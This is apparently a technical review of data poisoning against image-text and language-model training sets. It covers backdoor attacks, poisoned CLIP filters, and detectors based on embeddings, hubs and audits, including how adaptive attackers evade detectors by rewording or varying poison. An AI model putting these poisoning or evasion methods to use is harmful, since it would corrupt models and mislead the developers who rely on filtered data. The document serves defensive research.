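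Carlini and colleagues simulated the attack on their own copy of LAION-400M rather than putting poisoned images online. They replaced only images from domains they could have bought for a total of $1,000. The first experiment aimed to make CLIP misidentify chosen pictures. For each of ten labels, such as "apple", the researchers found 1,000 captions containing the word and replaced their images with a single unrelated picture. Because CLIP learns to match images with their captions, this should pull the picture's embedding towards that of the label.

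In the second experiment, they did the same with ten harmless pictures and captions that the dataset marked as unsafe. They targeted the safety filter that comes with the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.4. This filter blocks images whose CLIP embeddings are too similar to those of unwanted concepts.

The researchers then trained one CLIP model on the dataset with all these changes. The model gave the chosen wrong label to six of the ten pictures in the first experiment, and the safety filter flagged nine of the ten in the second. Targeting each picture required changing only 0.00025% of the dataset.

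The second result is more relevant to data filtering because it shows that poison can push a chosen item across a similarity threshold. But the researchers only caused false alarms and did not try to make the filter accept an unsafe image. They also did not use the poisoned model to select training data. If the same method works in the other direction, an attacker could teach an encoder to match a chosen picture with a false caption, and a filter based on CLIP scores would then keep the pair.

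Deduplication might have stopped this attack. The researchers used 1,000 identical copies of each picture, so a developer who removed duplicates after downloading the images would have kept only one of each. An attacker could respond by varying the copies, as Debenedetti and colleagues did with their spokes, but Carlini and colleagues did not test this.

Carlini and colleagues proposed that the publisher of a dataset include a cryptographic hash of each image, a short code that changes if the file changes at all. This defence does not depend on embeddings, and the publishers of six of the ten datasets in the study adopted it. However, it also rejects images that a website has only resized or compressed. For one collection of about three million images, checking the hashes would have left only a third. Three large datasets that appeared after the first version of the paper still had no hashes.

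Comparing embeddings instead would allow small changes, but many images would still fail. By April 2022, about 175 million of the 408 million images in LAION-400M had a CLIP similarity below 0.99 to the image originally at the same address. The researchers examined a few thousand of the affected domains and found no sign of an attack.

A poisoned encoder could do more damage than a poisoned document because developers reuse encoders. Most large public image–text datasets rely on OpenAI's CLIP, so a fault in that one model could affect all of them. The same reasoning applies to text encoders such as the one behind FineWeb-Edu. However, an attacker can't poison an existing encoder without access to its training data, and so would have to wait for a new version.

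### What miss rate is acceptable

Suppose a filter misses a share m of the documents it is meant to remove, and an attacker needs k documents in the training data. If each document has the same chance of passing, the attacker must plant about

k / m

documents. With k = 250 and a miss rate of 2%, that is 12,500. With a miss rate of 50% it is only 500. A better filter therefore makes the attack more expensive, but it would have to be extremely good to make the attack impossible, since a language model can write thousands of documents cheaply.

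The average miss rate is a poor guide to what an attacker can achieve, because researchers measure it on documents that nobody wrote to evade the filter. For documents that an attacker has already tested on a copy of the filter, the miss rate is close to 100%. Documents written from one template also tend to pass or fail together, so the attack may succeed completely even if the filter catches nearly everything else. The 98% that O'Brien and colleagues measured does not apply to backdoors, because a list of biological terms would not flag a poisoned page about software.

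For dangerous knowledge, missing the same 2% may be acceptable. With a threshold of 0.5, the classifier identified 0.94% of about 410 million documents as relevant, or about 3.9 million. If that number is right and the word list found 98% of the relevant documents, it missed about 79,000. This is a rough estimate, and the true number could be very different, because neither rate comes from a labelled sample of the real data. But 79,000 documents would be more than 300 times the number that Souly and colleagues needed for a backdoor, and the models trained on data filtered with the word list still scored near chance when the options were hidden.

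The difference probably arises because a simple backdoor is a single association that every poisoned document repeats, whereas expertise in a scientific field consists of thousands of separate facts. A random selection of missed papers will cover only some of those facts. A low average miss rate is therefore not enough if one missed document contains a complete set of instructions. Tests such as WMDP-Bio measure general knowledge of a field and might not detect that a model had memorised a single dangerous procedure.

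Developers can also check more easily whether a knowledge filter worked, because they can ask the finished model questions about the subject. They can't test for a backdoor this way unless they know the trigger. Hu and colleagues' poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% on general benchmarks after pretraining, compared with 58.3% for the clean model, and almost never produced the harmful command without the trigger.

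## Tests of detectors that look for poison in embeddings

Developers may be unable to find a backdoor in a finished model, but they can look for poisoned items before training. Embeddings may help, because poisoned items that share a trigger may form a dense group. If there are only a few, each may instead lie in an unusually sparse region. An item crafted to be a hub is a near neighbour of unusually many other items. Researchers have built detectors for each of these signs, but tested them mainly on image–text pairs, search collections and fine-tuning data, not on web text for pretraining.

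Thebaud, Joshi and colleagues (2023), in *Clustering Unsupervised Representations as Defense Against Poisoning Attacks*, used clustering to find poisoned recordings in a collection of one-second spoken commands. They added a quiet clap to 5,407 recordings of miscellaneous words and changed the labels to "left". They then trained an encoder without the labels, sorted the embeddings into 1,000 clusters, and discarded every recording whose label was in the minority in its cluster. With a second round of clustering, this removed 99.72% of the poisoned recordings and 5.50% of the clean ones, and the attack's success rate fell from 99.75% to 0.25%. The method needs a class label for every item, which web documents don't have.

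### Poison in sparse regions

Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025) worked without labels in *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining*. They used the 2.3 million pairs they could still download from CC3M, a web collection of captioned pictures. In their simplest attack, each poisoned picture had a small black-and-white patch and a caption naming a banana. Poisoning 0.01% of the pairs, about 230, was enough to make CLIP classify every test picture with the patch as a banana.

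Their detector works as follows:

1. Train a CLIP model on the untrusted data and use it to embed every pair.
2. Compare each picture with a random batch of about 2,000 pairs, and find its 16 nearest neighbours among the batch's pictures and captions.
3. Score how isolated the picture is.
4. Remove the pictures with the highest scores.

The method depends on small random batches. At a poison rate of 0.01%, a poisoned picture has about an 81% chance (0.9999²⁰⁴⁷) of being the only poisoned one in a batch of 2,048. All its neighbours are then clean, and they are far away because the model has learned to place pictures with the patch in a region of their own. In the full dataset, the same picture would have more than 200 poisoned neighbours and look like part of a dense group.

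The simplest score is d_k(x), the distance from a picture x to its k-th nearest neighbour. The simplified local outlier factor, or SLOF, compares this distance with the same distance for each of the neighbours:

SLOF(x) = (1/k) · Σ d_k(x) / d_k(o),

where the sum runs over the k nearest neighbours o. If x is 0.9 from its 16th neighbour and each neighbour is 0.6 from its own, the score is 1.5. A score near 1 means that x is no more isolated than its neighbours.

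Local intrinsic dimensionality measures how quickly the number of neighbours grows with distance. If F(r) is the share of items within distance r of x, the score is the limit of

r · F′(r) / F(r)

as r approaches 0. If F(r) grows in proportion to rᵐ, the score is m. A third score, DAO, combines the two ideas by raising each ratio in SLOF to the power of the neighbour's local dimension. In the example, a local dimension of 4 would turn 1.5 into about 5.1.

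Local dimensionality was unreliable on its own, but the distance score, SLOF and DAO worked well with one image encoder, ResNet-50. In ten attacks, a random poisoned image had a higher SLOF score than a random clean one at least 97% of the time. The next table shows how much clean data a developer would lose by setting the threshold to catch 95% of the poison.

| Attack | ResNet-50, SLOF | ViT-B/16, SLOF | ViT-B/16, distance only |
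|---|---|---|---|
| Faint overlay | 0.03% | 62.72% | 0.07% |
| Patch | 0.25% | 22.91% | 6.23% |
| Colour filter | 0.27% | 12.77% | 1.23% |
| Three triggers, several targets | 4.36% | 56.07% | 68.86% |
| Patch on pictures with correct captions | 11.23% | 79.08% | 84.17% |

The last attack adds the patch only to pictures whose captions already mention a banana. It is probably harder to detect because these pictures also resemble clean pictures of bananas. The results were much worse with ViT-B/16, but a developer can use ResNet-50 to clean the data and then train any other model on what remains.

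When Huang and colleagues removed the 10% of pairs with the highest DAO scores and trained a new model, the patch attack's success rate fell from 100% to 0%, and that of the attack with several targets fell from 75% to 15%. Accuracy on ImageNet changed by at most about one percentage point, perhaps partly because some of the removed pictures were useless, such as placeholders for images that were no longer available.

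The detector also found 798 similar pictures of birthday cakes in the original CC3M, all with the same caption, which had apparently created a backdoor by accident. The researchers derived a trigger pattern from the cake pictures and added it to unrelated pictures. Their own CLIP model then matched those pictures to the cake caption 92% of the time, and a public model trained on a larger collection did so 99% of the time. Patterns made the same way for a different caption worked only 45% of the time on their model and 13% on the public one.

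Scoring the whole dataset took about 15 minutes on four A100 GPUs, or one GPU-hour. Training the CLIP model that produces the embeddings took about another 100 GPU-hours. If both times grew in proportion to the data, screening a billion pairs would take about 435 GPU-hours for scoring and 43,000 for training.

The researchers tested the detector against one adaptive attacker, who could change the training objective to make poisoned pictures look less isolated, but detection improved slightly. The test doesn't show whether an attacker who can only plant data, and has no control over training, could evade the detector by choosing different pictures or captions.

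### Comparing the neighbours of pictures and captions

*TraceGuard* describes a detector that uses a fixed public encoder, OpenAI's CLIP ViT-B/32, so the developer doesn't have to train a model on suspect data first. It assumes that even if every poisoned pair looks plausible, the pairs must reinforce one another to change the trained model. The detector looks for this reinforcement with six features:

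- **Neighbour support from picture to text** is the average similarity between an item's caption and the captions of the ten most similar pictures. A low value is suspicious.
- **Neighbour support from text to picture** reverses the comparison.
- **Neighbour disagreement** measures whether going from an item to its picture neighbours and then to their text neighbours leads to different items than going in the opposite order.
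- **The support gap** measures how much less similar an item is to its neighbours in the other kind of data.
- **Phrase frequency** is the share of the dataset that contains the item's most common phrase.
- **Erasure gain** is the largest increase in support from deleting one phrase from the caption.

The features have different scales, so the detector converts them into ranks and combines the ranks into five rankings. It then counts how many of the five rankings have an item in the top 10%. Averaging all six ranks worked much worse, because a strong signal in one feature was averaged out by weak signals in the others.

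To decide how much to remove, the detector takes the top share p of one ranking and computes the contrast c, which is the average count inside that set minus the average outside it. It chooses the p that maximises

p · (c − 2).

If the top 5% has a contrast of 3.5 and the top 10% has a contrast of 2.5, their values are 0.075 and 0.05, so the detector starts with the top 5%. It may then replace this set with all items that share a suspicious phrase, or with a smaller set whose feature values are clearly separated from the rest.

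The researchers tested the detector on 19 attack set-ups, which included training CLIP models and fine-tuning models that answer questions about pictures. The averages weight each attack equally.

| Filter | Poison removed | Clean data removed |
|---|---|---|
| *TraceGuard* | 98.44% | 5.38% |
| VDC, which checks whether picture and text agree | 46.90% | 23.04% |
| CLIP score | 36.54% | 4.55% |
| Detector by Huang and colleagues | 7.41% | 3.76% |

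The last result is surprising, since that detector had done well in its developers' own tests. It found only 4.8% of the poison even for the patch attack. *TraceGuard* doesn't explain the difference. Dataset size may be part of the reason, because this version of the patch attack used 100,000 pairs instead of 2.3 million.

After filtering with TraceGuard, the attack succeeded at most 1% of the time in 13 of the 19 set-ups. The next table shows the three attacks with the lowest detection rates, followed by the two for which the detector removed the most clean data.

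| Attack | Poison removed | Clean data removed | Change in attack success (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBV | 90.00% | 5.79% | +2.4 |
| ToxicTextCLIP | 91.33% | 4.14% | +0.9 |
| TokenSwap | 92.13% | 7.87% | −43.3 |
| PoisonedEncoder | 100.00% | 10.04% | −100.0 |
| BadMLLM | 99.45% | 16.17% | −95.5 |

ToxicTextCLIP still worked 94% of the time after the detector had removed more than nine tenths of its poison. In a separate test, the researchers removed the detected poison but kept all the clean data, and the attack succeeded 79% of the time. When they also removed the poison the detector had missed, the attack succeeded 1.6% of the time. This fits the finding by Souly and colleagues that the number of poisoned items left in the data matters more than the share removed.

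The detector's performance also depends heavily on its encoder and on what else is in the data. For the BadCLIP++ attack, it found 100% of the poison with CLIP ViT-B/32 as the encoder but 1% with the closely related ViT-B/16. It found less than 1% of the BadCLIP++ poison in a dataset that combined four attacks in equal amounts. It found none in four resampled datasets with poison rates below 5%, although it removed 10% of each dataset. A low poison rate alone does not explain that failure, because the detector found all of this poison in the main test, where the rate was about 0.3%.

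The researchers also tested the detector against attackers who knew exactly how it works and changed the pictures, the wording or both to evade it. For BadCLIP++, changing both, with four alternative wordings, cut detection from 100% to 1%, but it also cut the attack's success rate without any filter from 87% to 8%. For another attack, Text-Guided Backdoor, using two wordings instead of one cut detection from 100% to 13% without weakening the attack. After filtering, the adapted attack succeeded 16% of the time, compared with 2% for the original.

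### Looking for crafted hubs

*Adversarial Hubness Detector* (Habler, Narajala and colleagues, 2026) describes an open-source tool that scans a search collection for hubs. Its developers work at Cisco, a networking and security company, and Tel Aviv University, and two of the Cisco staff are also affiliated with OWASP, a software-security organisation. The tool identifies individual items for a person to inspect, whereas hubness reduction lowers the scores of hubs in general.

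It runs up to 10,000 queries, half of them random documents and half cluster centres, and retrieves the 20 nearest items for each. It then combines several signals:

- **Neighbour count.** The tool counts how often each item appears, giving more weight to high ranks and short distances. It subtracts the median and divides by the median absolute deviation, the typical distance from the median. A few extreme hubs would distort an ordinary mean and standard deviation, but they barely affect these medians.
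- **Spread across topics.** The tool sorts the queries into n clusters and finds the share pⱼ of an item's appearances that come from each cluster j. The spread is −Σ pⱼ log pⱼ / log n, which is 0 if all appearances come from one cluster and 1 if they are spread evenly.
- **Stability.** The tool adds random noise to the queries and checks whether the item still appears as often.

Researchers planted ten hubs in each of two image collections of about 5,000 items. Nine of the ten highest-scoring items were planted hubs, and the top 20 included all ten. In a collection of financial texts, the five highest-scoring items were the five planted hubs. Spread across topics helped because general hubs scored 0.92 on this measure and hubs aimed at one topic scored 0.06.

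The evidence for the stability signal is harder to interpret. The tool treats stable items as suspicious, and hubs made by a method adapted from Zhang, Suya and colleagues were stable. But the researchers also credit the signal with detecting hubs made by averaging embeddings, even though the number of times those hubs appeared changed by up to 68% when the researchers added noise.

Hubs aimed at a single topic, which had largely escaped hubness reduction, could also escape this tool. When the collection contained 15 harmless general hubs and ten harmful single-topic hubs, the harmless ones filled all ten places on the review list. The tool found all the harmful hubs once the researchers restricted the queries to the targeted topic, but a defender would have to know that topic or scan many topics separately.

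To estimate the rate of false alarms, Habler and colleagues scanned a million unpoisoned passages from MS MARCO. Every passage scored below 10, while planted hubs had scored between 13 and 17. However, those hubs were planted in much smaller collections, so the test doesn't show that a hub hidden among a million passages would score as high.

The attackers in these tests did not know about the detector, and the researchers leave adaptive attacks to future work. The attacks also produced embeddings directly, without finding a picture or text that an encoder would map to them. Hubs made from actual pictures or text might be weaker and harder to spot.

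All of these tests used search collections, not training sets. A developer could count neighbours in a training set in the same way, which might reveal an item designed to pass a CLIP filter when paired with many different items. Counting neighbours would probably miss most poisoned documents, because a document doesn't need to be near many others to teach a model a backdoor.

### Poison that looks like ordinary data

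Detectors have done worse on fine-tuning data in which the poisoned examples look like normal ones. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) gave a language model a hidden instruction to favour a target, such as the United Kingdom. They had it write short answers to prompts from a general instruction set of 52,000 examples, then removed every answer that mentioned the target or seemed to favour it. Other models trained on the remaining answers still came to favour the target, for example by naming it as their favourite country.

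The researchers tested eleven defences, including a control that removed 10% of the examples at random. Some of the defenders knew exactly how the attack worked and what its target was. The table shows how often GPT-4.1 mini named the target when asked 50 questions about its favourites. Models trained on clean data almost never named it.

| Defence | United Kingdom | Stalin | Reagan | Catholicism |
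|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random removal (control) | 36% | 59% | 78% | 66% |
| Language model told about the attack | 32% | 55% | 68% | 46% |
| Paraphrasing every answer | 52% | 22% | 24% | 32% |
| Activation clustering | 30% | 49% | 64% | 56% |
| Spectral signatures | 36% | 65% | 78% | 72% |
| SPECTRE | 36% | 57% | 82% | 56% |
| Isolation forest | 32% | 76% | 68% | 50% |
| Classifier trained on examples of the poison | 36% | 0% | 56% | 34% |

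Activation clustering, spectral signatures, SPECTRE and isolation forest all failed to stop the attack. They searched embeddings from a public sentence encoder for suspicious clusters, items that stand out along the main directions of variation, or items that are easy to separate from the rest. Paraphrasing more than halved the attack's effect for three of the four targets but did not remove it.

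The language model that was told about the attack flagged at most 5.8% of the examples. One answer it flagged in the pro-British data named tea and rain as two liquids. The same kind of check had found every poisoned example in several simpler attacks.

Two features of the experiment made detection especially difficult. The datasets were entirely poisoned, so the embedding detectors had no clean majority to compare the poison with. The attackers had also discarded answers that GPT-5.1-mini flagged as suspicious, and the defenders then used the same model to look for suspicious answers. The attack was in effect adapted to the language-model defence, but not to the embedding detectors.

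The attack also needs a large share of the data. In another test, 2,000 poisoned examples out of 5,000 worked about as well as 4,000 out of 10,000, which suggests that the share matters more than the number. Souly and colleagues found the opposite for simple backdoors. The attack is therefore more realistic for someone who supplies a whole fine-tuning dataset than for someone who plants a few web pages.

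*The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (Furukawa and Oprea, 2026) tests detectors on a smaller amount of poison. The attacker contributes to a crowdsourced dataset of mathematics questions and wants the trained model to reveal other people's questions. The attacker submits ordinary questions with answers, plus exchanges in which the user asks for a question on a topic and the reply is one of the attacker's own questions. With one model, 100 poisoned examples among 5,040 clean ones raised the share of questions the attacker could recover almost word for word from 2.4% to 8.4%.

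They tried three detectors of unusual text and a language model that judged each example. They summarised the results with F1, the measure that Penedo and colleagues used for the FineWeb-Edu classifier. In terms of precision (the share of flagged items that are poisoned) and recall (the share of poisoned items that the detector flags), the formula is

F1 = 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall).

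The best detector, CVDD, had a precision of 0.369, a recall of 0.388 and an F1 of 0.378 when it examined only the replies. It missed about 61% of the poisoned examples, and most of the examples it flagged were clean. Most of the other detector settings found no poison, and the language model's F1 was 0.024. The attacker had not adapted to any of these detectors.

These detectors failed because they look for unusual examples, and a request for an algebra question is not unusual in a mathematics dataset. The successful detectors looked for patterns shared by many examples, such as a patch or a repeated phrase. The requests for questions in Furukawa and Oprea's poison also share a pattern, because they all follow one template. A check for repeated phrases might have found them, but Furukawa and Oprea did not test one. Nobody has identified the features that carry the preference in *Phantom Transfer*,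 so it is unclear what a detector should look for.

### False positives in a billion items

Even a detector that finds nearly all the poison can flag far more clean data than poison when poison is rare. Suppose a dataset contains a billion clean items and 250 poisoned ones, and a detector performs as well as TraceGuard did on average. It would find about 246 of the poisoned items and remove

0.0538 × 1,000,000,000 = 53.8 million

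clean ones. Only about one in 219,000 removed items would be poisoned, and F1 would be about 0.000009. For half of the flagged items to be poisoned, the false-positive rate would have to be about 0.000025%. The best rate in the tests by Huang and colleagues, 0.03%, would still mean 300,000 false positives.

People could not check 54 million items by hand. At one minute each, it would take one person about 450 years of full-time work. Removing them all automatically may be acceptable, because pipelines such as FineWeb-Edu's already discard most of the data they start with. But the losses may fall mainly on particular sources. TraceGuard removed 20% of an unpoisoned mixture of four image collections, including 41% of the pictures from CC3M but only 6% of those from another collection.

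The calculation also assumes that detection rates would stay the same with far less poison. A rate of 250 in a billion is one four-hundredth of the lowest rate Huang and colleagues tested. TraceGuard's initial suspicious set is always at least 1% of the data, or 10 million items here. Even if all 250 poisoned items were in that set and shared a phrase, they would make up at most 0.0025% of it, probably too little for the detector to flag the phrase.

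## Audits of released datasets

An audit examines a dataset after its developers have filtered and released it, so any errors it finds were made by a filter in real use on ordinary web data. Most of the evidence concerns two collections of captioned images, LAION-5B and DataComp. Auditors have found sexually explicit material, images of child sexual abuse, and captions that only repeat words printed in the picture. These auditors were not looking for poison. In a rare search for it, the CISPA team found one Nepenthes page in FineWeb.

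### Captions printed in the picture

CLIP recognizes text in images, so a pair can get a high CLIP score when the picture contains words from its caption, even if the caption describes nothing else in the picture. In *Parrot Captions Teach CLIP to Spot Text*, Lin, He and colleagues (2023) looked for such images in LAION-2B, the English part of LAION-5B, whose pairs all had CLIP scores of at least 0.28. They ran text-recognition software on 1.985 billion LAION-2B images and found text in 54.6%. In 663.6 million (33.4%), the text included at least one word of the caption. Typical examples were book covers, posters, advertisements and presentation slides.

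To measure how the text affected the scores, the researchers erased it and filled the gaps from the surrounding pixels. Erasing also damages the picture, so for comparison they erased areas shaped like the text in other images. They scored every version with ViT-B/32, the CLIP model that LAION had used.

| Version of the images | Average CLIP score |
|---|---|
| Images without text | 0.322 |
| Images with text, unaltered | 0.336 |
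| Images with text, random areas erased | 0.326 |
| Images with text, all text erased | 0.297 |
| Images with text, only caption words erased | 0.299 |

Erasing all the text lowered the average by 0.029 more than erasing random areas did. The average was still above 0.28, so many of these pairs would probably have passed the filter without their text, though the average alone doesn't show how many.

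Another test by Lin and colleagues shows more directly that text alone can be enough to pass a similarity threshold. They made images of a single word on a plain background and scored each one with that word as its caption. The scores averaged 0.317, with a standard deviation of 0.030. If they are normally distributed, about 89% of these images would pass LAION-2B's threshold, although LAION's other rules, such as a minimum file size, would remove some of them. An attacker could therefore try a typographic attack, which means printing a false caption on an unrelated picture. This takes far less skill than crafting a hub. The pass rate may differ for real photographs with printed captions, since these images had plain backgrounds.

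Pairs like these make poor training data. The researchers trained CLIP models on sets of 12 million pairs. Accuracy on ImageNet was 31.4% with a random set, 37.0% with images without text, and 12.9% with images that all had text. Tests with sets of 3 million pairs showed that the problem was captions repeating the text in the image, not the text itself. When the images contained text but none of the caption's words, accuracy was 13.2%, about the same as with a random set (13.1%). When every word of the caption appeared in the image, accuracy was 1.3%.

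Pairs with higher CLIP scores can train a worse model. Lin and colleagues also sorted pairs by how much their scores fell after the text was removed from the images. Pairs that lost at least 0.3 had an average original score of 0.376, and a model trained on them reached 0.6% accuracy on ImageNet. Pairs whose scores rose had a lower average original score, 0.319, but a model trained on them reached 12.3%. Raising the score threshold would have favoured the first group.

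CLIP filtering probably increased the share of caption words that also appear as text in the image. That share is 15.4% in LAION-2B, compared with 6.2% in CC12M, whose developers filtered with rules instead of CLIP. The two collections differ in other ways, so this comparison doesn't prove that the filter was responsible. CLIP's bias toward such text may also grow when developers train a new CLIP model on filtered data. OpenCLIP, trained on LAION-2B, gave the single-word images an average score of 0.368, although scores from different models are not strictly comparable.

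Researchers had proposed remedies before this audit. *T-MARS* (2023) describes a filter that masks the text in each picture, scores the pair again and drops it if the score is no longer high. In *The Devil is in the Details* (2023), Yu, Tian and colleagues scored mirror images instead. OpenAI had not trained CLIP on mirrored pictures, so it reads reversed writing poorly but still recognises most objects.

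Lin and colleagues removed every picture with detectable text, applied stricter quality thresholds and deduplicated the rest, which left 107 million pairs. A model trained on these pairs gave the single-word images an average score of only 0.163. Its ImageNet accuracy was 52.6%, compared with 63.3% for OpenAI's model, which was trained on almost four times as many pairs.

Removing all text can make a model worse at answering questions about writing in pictures. In a test with BLIP, another image–text model, training on pictures without text lowered accuracy on such questions from 15.4% to 13.7%, while training only on pictures with text raised it to 19.1%. Yu and colleagues suspected that CLIP filtering also discards useful pictures of digits. When they added 1.6 million such pictures to their filtered data, digit-recognition accuracy rose from 12.2% to 30.4%, but ImageNet accuracy fell by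 about one percentage point.

The weakness persists despite these remedies, and *TikZero* (2025), a paper on generating scientific figures, lists it as a known limitation of CLIPScore. Some newer pipelines don't use the original captions. The one in *TuringViT* (2026) generates several new captions for each picture and verifies them. *A Matched-Budget Audit Framework for Recaptioned Image-Text Supervision Distributions* (2026) describes a check for generated captions in which a second model answers yes-or-no questions about a picture without seeing its caption. The share of "no" answers is used as a measure of risk. This check tests details separately instead of reducing the whole comparison to one number, as a CLIP score does.

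### What CLIP filtering removed from DataComp

Schuhmann and colleagues did not save the data that LAION's filter rejected, so an auditor would have to rebuild it to check those decisions. But DataComp's developers published their collection as it stood before CLIP filtering, as CommonPool. *Who's in and who's out?* applied DataComp's threshold for ViT-L/14 to 12.8 million of CommonPool's image-text pairs and compared how often different kinds of data passed. The threshold keeps 30% of pairs overall.

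Of the pairs with English captions, 48% passed. English made up 35.5% of the captions, so only about 20% of the other pairs can have passed. Websites with non-Western country domains also had lower pass rates. That gap was smaller for English text alone, but it did not always disappear.

The researchers used Amazon's face-analysis software to label about 11,000 pictures that showed one face. Pictures of men outnumbered pictures of women by 42% before filtering and by 64% after. Among people who appeared to be under 20, girls outnumbered boys and passed the filter more often. Captions with words such as "lesbian" or "transgender" failed the filter more often than captions with other identity terms. The filter removed pictures labelled Asian most often, followed by those labelled White, Latino and Black.

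These differences do not prove that CLIP treats otherwise similar pictures differently. The software that assigned the labels makes mistakes, and some groups may appear more often on websites with poor captions, so even a filter that correctly rejected every bad caption could produce the same gaps. In either case, a model trained on the filtered data gets fewer examples of the groups that pass less often.

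CLIP filtering favours work that people produce for sale. Stock-photo websites had the highest pass rate of any category, 20 percentage points above the next, probably because they need accurate captions to sell their pictures. Many of these stock photos are copyrighted, and some were thumbnails without a watermark. A marketplace for teachers' worksheets also had one of the highest pass rates.

The audit also found unwanted material that had passed DataComp's own safety filter. Of roughly 400,000 pairs whose websites the researchers could categorise, 4,104 came from sites in a category that covers pornography, nudity, extremism and violence. CLIP filtering kept 1,038 of these, or 25%, only slightly less than the 30% it kept overall. At the same rates, the full 12.8 billion pairs would include about 130 million from such sites before CLIP filtering and 33 million after.

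These are counts of pairs from such sites, and many of the pictures may be harmless. The researchers found sexually explicit captions in 211 of the 4,104 pairs, and 11 of those passed the CLIP filter. That suggests the full dataset has a few hundred thousand such pairs, but an estimate from 11 cases is imprecise. The researchers did not look at the pictures, so they could not count explicit images with innocent captions.

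A filter with a low miss rate can still leave a lot of unwanted material in a large dataset. DataComp's developers used face-detection software to blur faces and reported that it found about 90.5% of faces in a test. In a later audit of the same collection, *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems*, Hong, Hutson and colleagues (2025) estimated that the software had missed at least 100 million images of real faces. They also estimated that the collection contained at least 136,000 images of résumés. The blurring step does not compare embeddings, but misses add up in the same way for any filter.

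### How Thiel searched LAION-5B

The most serious failure an audit has found is the presence of child sexual abuse images in LAION-5B. LAION had used CLIP embeddings to remove illegal content, but it had only tagged other sexual images, using an "unsafe" score between 0 and 1. A small classifier network calculated this score from each image's CLIP embedding.

Schuhmann and colleagues published test results for an earlier version of the classifier, which used a different image network. That version detected 96.5% of unsafe test images and wrongly flagged 8.0% of safe ones. The test covered sexual content in general, so it didn't measure how well LAION could detect illegal images.

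Thiel (2023), in *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models*, searched the dataset's image links for child sexual abuse material (CSAM) at the Stanford Internet Observatory. Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse* explains that the researchers did not view abuse images. They combined several methods, which Thiel described in an interview with Hendrix (2023), in *Exposing the Rotten Reality of AI Training Data*:

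1. They chose the links most likely to lead to such material, mainly by LAION's own unsafe score, and submitted them to PhotoDNA. This Microsoft service computes a perceptual hash, a fingerprint that survives small changes to an image, and compares it with the fingerprints of known abuse images.
2. They sent the matches to the Canadian Centre for Child Protection, a charity whose staff may legally view such images, for confirmation.
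3. They used the embeddings of confirmed images to find their nearest neighbours in the dataset, and submitted those to PhotoDNA as well.
4. They ran a classifier from the child-safety organisation Thorn on images that PhotoDNA had not matched, and sent the highest-scoring ones to the Canadian centre.
5. They compared the cryptographic hashes in LAION's records with a list from the US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children.

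PhotoDNA matched 27 images in one segment of the dataset. Searching for their neighbours returned 2,773 results, according to MediaPost's *AI Data Trained On Models Containing Child Sexual Abuse*. Over the whole project, neighbour searches produced hundreds of thousands of candidates.

404 Media's *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed After Discovery of Child Sexual Abuse* (2023) reported that the search identified 3,226 suspected cases in total, of which outside organisations validated 1,008. That is about one suspected case per 1.8 million entries. The other 2,218 may include real cases, because some images were no longer online and in others the person's age was unclear.

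Embeddings worked better here for searching the dataset than they had for filtering it. Thiel told Hendrix that LAION's original filter had compared images with a list of keywords, including legal terms that an image model would not interpret correctly. Starting from confirmed images avoids this problem because the search doesn't rely on words to describe what an image looks like, but an outside organisation has to confirm the first examples.

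### What the search could miss

The unsafe score determined where most of the search began, so images with low scores were less likely to be checked. PhotoDNA recognises only images that someone has already reported, and it cannot check dead links, which were about 30% of those the team tested. Cryptographic hashes work even for dead links because LAION had stored them in advance, but resizing or recompressing an image changes its hash completely. A neighbour search misses images that do not resemble any confirmed one. Thorn's classifier can find new material, but it makes mistakes, so people have to confirm what it flags.

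Thiel considered the total a significant undercount. If working and dead links were equally likely to lead to abuse images, the true number would be about 43% higher (1 / 0.7 ≈ 1.43). He told Hendrix his gut feeling was that the true number was two to five times the number found.

Most of the images found had an unsafe score above 0.9, but this is weak evidence of how the classifier scored such images overall, because the search concentrated on high scores. LAION (2024) later compared the whole dataset with lists of known files and found that the overwhelming majority of matches scored above 0.99. LAION's classifier had evidently classified most of the known images as sexual content. They remained in the dataset mainly because LAION had chosen to tag such content instead of removing it.

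### Cleaning the dataset

LAION withdrew LAION-5B in December 2023 and published a revised version, Re-LAION-5B, in August 2024. LAION compared the dataset with 16.2 million hashes of images and links from the Canadian centre and the UK's Internet Watch Foundation, and with 3,114 hashes from Thiel. The Canadian list matched 1,129 entries, the British list 18 and Thiel's 1,714. LAION removed 2,236 links, including all 1,008 validated cases. This is fewer than the 2,861 total matches, presumably because the lists overlap.

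LAION could remove illegal images without opening any images because it had computed a hash for every image in 2023. It had done so to defend against replaced images, in response to the poisoning study by Carlini and colleagues.

LAION calls 2,236 a strict upper bound and Thiel calls his own total an undercount, but they are describing different quantities. LAION's figure is an upper bound on working links to material that its partners already knew about in July 2024, because many of the 2,236 links are probably dead. It does not cover images that nobody had reported or altered copies whose cryptographic hashes no longer match, so LAION's argument that the low count refutes claims of many thousands of links is too strong.

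Publishing a cleaned dataset creates another risk, since anyone with the old version could compare the two and identify the illegal links. To hide the 2,236 links, LAION removed them along with millions of others. One version of Re-LAION-5B also leaves out 65 million pairs with an unsafe score above 0.95 and suspicious words in the caption. A stricter version leaves out 176 million pairs, including most sexual content, by lowering the limit on the unsafe score to 0.45.

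Datasets for training safety filters can contain the same material. The Canadian Centre for Child Protection's *Child sexual abuse and exploitation images identified in dataset* reports nearly 680 known or suspected images of abuse or other harm to minors in NudeNet, a collection of more than 700,000 images that researchers use to train nudity detectors. The centre did not search for material it had no record of, so its count may also be too low.

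### Why random samples miss rare poison

Suppose a dataset of a billion documents includes 250 poisoned ones, the number that was enough for a backdoor in experiments by Souly and colleagues. A randomly chosen document is poisoned with probability p = 250 / 1,000,000,000 = 0.00000025. The chance that a sample of n documents contains at least one poisoned document is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

For this to reach 95%, n must be

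ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3 / p ≈ 12 million.

One person would need about 100 years of full-time work to read them at one minute per document. The reader would also have to recognise the poisoned text, which might be a fluent paragraph with one false statement.

Small samples can still reveal common faults. If a developer reads 1,000 random documents and finds none poisoned, they can reasonably conclude with 95% confidence that less than about 0.3% of the data is poisoned. In a dataset of a billion documents, that could still mean up to about 3 million poisoned ones.

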